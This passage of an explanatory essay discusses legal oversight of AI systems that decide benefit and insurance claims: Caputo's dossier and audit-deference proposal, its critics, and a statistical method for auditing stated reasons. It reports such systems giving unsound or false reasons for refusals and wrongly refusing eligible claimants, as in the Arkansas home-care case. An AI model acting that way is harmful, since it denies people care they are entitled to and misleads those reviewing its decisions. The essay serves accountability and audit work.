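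A reversal also doesn't show whether the stated reason was true, because refusals with true reasons and refusals with false ones can both be reversed. If a doctor forgot to send a scan, "insufficient documentation" was a true reason, and the insurer may properly approve the treatment once the scan arrives. But HHS OIG (2022) also found refusals that cited missing documentation when the records already in the file were sufficient.

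Reversal rates are most useful for deciding where to audit. For one kind of rehabilitation care, they ranged from 14 to 86 percent across insurers, according to the American Hospital Association. To explain a gap that wide, an auditor has to read the files, including those of patients who never appealed.

### Caputo's proposal to judge the system

Some scholars think courts should pay less attention to individual decisions. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that judges see too few cases to supervise an algorithm, and that correcting errors one at a time misses faults in the system. He puts more trust in agencies' own quality checks. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, by the law professor Nicholas Caputo, develops a similar idea into rules that courts could apply.

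The first is a Model and System Dossier, which an agency would add to its official record whenever it adopts an AI system for making rules or deciding cases. High-stakes systems would need fuller dossiers than a system that sorts the post. The right-hand column below lists what a person challenging a refusal might find in each part.

| Element | What the agency documents | Possible use in a challenge |
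|---|---|---|
| Identity, scope and role | What the system does, and whether people review its output and use their discretion | Shows whether anyone could have overridden the verdict |
| Data provenance | Training and operating data, with known gaps | Reveals that the system never received a type of evidence |
| Performance evaluation | Accuracy, consistency and error rates, including for different groups | Shows that people like her get more wrong refusals |
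| Stress testing | Attempts to make the system fail, and faults left uncorrected | Identifies a known fault that fits her case |
| Monitoring plan | How the agency detects declining performance, and what triggers a review | Shows that the agency ignored its own warning level |
| Explanatory outputs | What the agency can reconstruct about a decision, and the limits of those explanations | Undermines a reason that the agency knew to be unreliable |
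| Change log | Retraining, new data and other changes, with reasons | Establishes which version refused her |
| Governance | Who owns the system and can authorise changes | Tells her who has to answer |
| Procurement | Audit rights, access to data and trade-secret limits | Shows what the vendor withheld and why |

The second part deals with updates. Full public consultation before every adjustment would make it impractical to improve a system, but unannounced updates could change the rule that an agency applies in practice. Caputo would require an agency making a "material" change to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. Caputo suggests four factors for recognising such a change: whether it affects how often the system approves claims, which facts drive its decisions, how it treats particular groups, or its basic architecture.

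The most original factor is which facts drive decisions. In his example, a model for disability claims relies mainly on work history until retraining makes it rely on medical evidence. The approval rate might not change, but claimants would need to prepare their cases differently. He suggests detecting such shifts by comparing the network's internal activity on a fixed set of test cases before and after the update. For now, changing one fact at a time in those cases would probably work better, since Karvonen and colleagues found that tools for reading activations didn't help predict which edits mattered.

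He expects a legal objection, because the Supreme Court has barred judges from demanding more consultation on rule changes than the Administrative Procedure Act requires. He answers that a material update in effect amends the rule, so the Act's existing procedures should apply.

Under the third part, deference to audit, judges would ask whether the agency had compiled the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification. If it had, they would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. An agency that skipped this work would face more sceptical review. Caputo thinks that requiring agencies to justify each AI-assisted decision in the traditional way invites after-the-fact reasons and tests only whether the agency can give a persuasive explanation.

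The auditors would include units inside agencies, outside bodies such as inspectors general, and a central office for high-impact systems. If a court found a fault, it could cancel the affected decisions or leave them in force while the agency corrected the system. He prefers to keep the decisions in force where cancelling them all would leave huge numbers of people uncertain of their status, but accepts that cancellation may be necessary if a system has systematically refused eligible claimants.

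The plan has practical weaknesses. Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between* points out that judges usually review the decision as written and may never learn how an agency used AI. Adam Crews, a contributor, expects today's judges to ask where the statute requires such disclosure. Congress would probably have to write the dossier into law. Caputo also says his plan fails if the cost of auditing rises as fast as the complexity of the systems, because the dossier will then become one more layer of paperwork.

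### The people a good system gets wrong

If an audit shows that an agency's system decides 98 percent of claims correctly, 2,000 out of 100,000 claimants still get the wrong decision. None of them can learn from the audit why that happened, so the system's overall accuracy is little help to a claimant who has lost her home care.

Caputo replies that the presumption can be overcome. The dossier protects an agency that has done the work, but challengers can also use it to find specific flaws, such as a bias that the agency's own tests missed. They could not win merely by asserting that AI is untrustworthy.

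That answer works when an error belongs to a pattern. If the dossier shows that the system wrongly refuses 9 percent of claimants with several part-time jobs and 1 percent of everyone else, a claimant with three part-time jobs has a strong argument. The dossier doesn't help someone who was refused because the system misread one document, since error rates don't show individual mistakes. She needs the record of her own case. She may also need an expert to read the dossier. Most people in her position don't appeal.

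A single reason can also expose a fault in the system. Center for Progressive Reform's *AI as 'Arbitrary' Intelligence* describes an Arkansas algorithm that assessed disabled people's needs and cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". Anyone who read that reason could see that the program treated a missing foot as a healthy one. An auditor who checked only overall accuracy might have taken much longer to notice the error.

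Caputo would keep individual reasons. He wants refusal letters to give the actual grounds and the evidence that would help on appeal. He would also have agencies check citations against the file and use similar cases to test claims about what drove a decision. The risk is that judges will apply the presumption and neglect these parts of his proposal. A good audit should count in favour of the agency's method, but the agency should still have to defend in court the reason it gave the person bringing the case.

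### Auditing a sample of reasons

An auditor can also check the reasons themselves. Suppose an operator's checker has issued 100,000 verdicts. An auditor draws 400 at random, tests each stated reason by changing the cited fact and rerunning the case, and finds that 12 reasons fail. The estimated failure rate is 3 percent (12 ÷ 400), so the reasons for about 3,000 of the 100,000 verdicts would fail the same test.

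Another sample of 400 would give a somewhat different number. For a sample of size *n* with a failure rate of *p*, a standard 95 percent range, known as the Wilson interval, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

Here the range runs from 1.7 to 5.2 percent, or about 1,700 to 5,200 verdicts. It depends mostly on the sample size and hardly at all on the total of 100,000 verdicts. Even if all 400 reasons had passed, the true failure rate could plausibly have been as high as about 0.75 percent, or 750 verdicts.

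The test can also be wrong. Suppose it fails 2 percent of sound reasons and catches 80 percent of bad ones. If *r* is the true share of bad reasons, the auditor should expect a failure rate of 0.8*r* + 0.02(1 − *r*). If that rate is 3 percent, *r* is about 1.3 percent. On these figures, about eight of the 12 failures would be false alarms and four would be bad reasons. The auditor should therefore repeat the test on all 12 with more runs before accusing the operator.

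The sample also has to include enough of the verdicts that matter. If 90,000 of 100,000 verdicts are approvals, a random sample of 400 will contain only about 40 refusals. The auditor could instead draw 200 approvals and 200 refusals, then weight the results by each group's share of all verdicts.

Next, the auditor should check what the failures have in common. Suppose 10 of the 12 came from the 50 sampled applicants with temporary contracts. Their failure rate would be 20 percent, against 0.6 percent for everyone else in the sample. An auditor who checks enough groups will find some differences by chance, so she should confirm this one with a new sample of applicants on temporary contracts. If the new sample confirms the difference, the operator should review the cases of all applicants on temporary contracts, including those who never complained.

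The 12 applicants whose reasons failed should have their cases reopened once the repeat test confirms the failure, although their verdicts may turn out to be right. For an applicant outside the sample, the 3 percent failure rate is only a first estimate of the chance that her reason was unsound. Neither she nor the operator can infer from the audit that it was sound, so if she appeals, somebody has to test the reason in her file.
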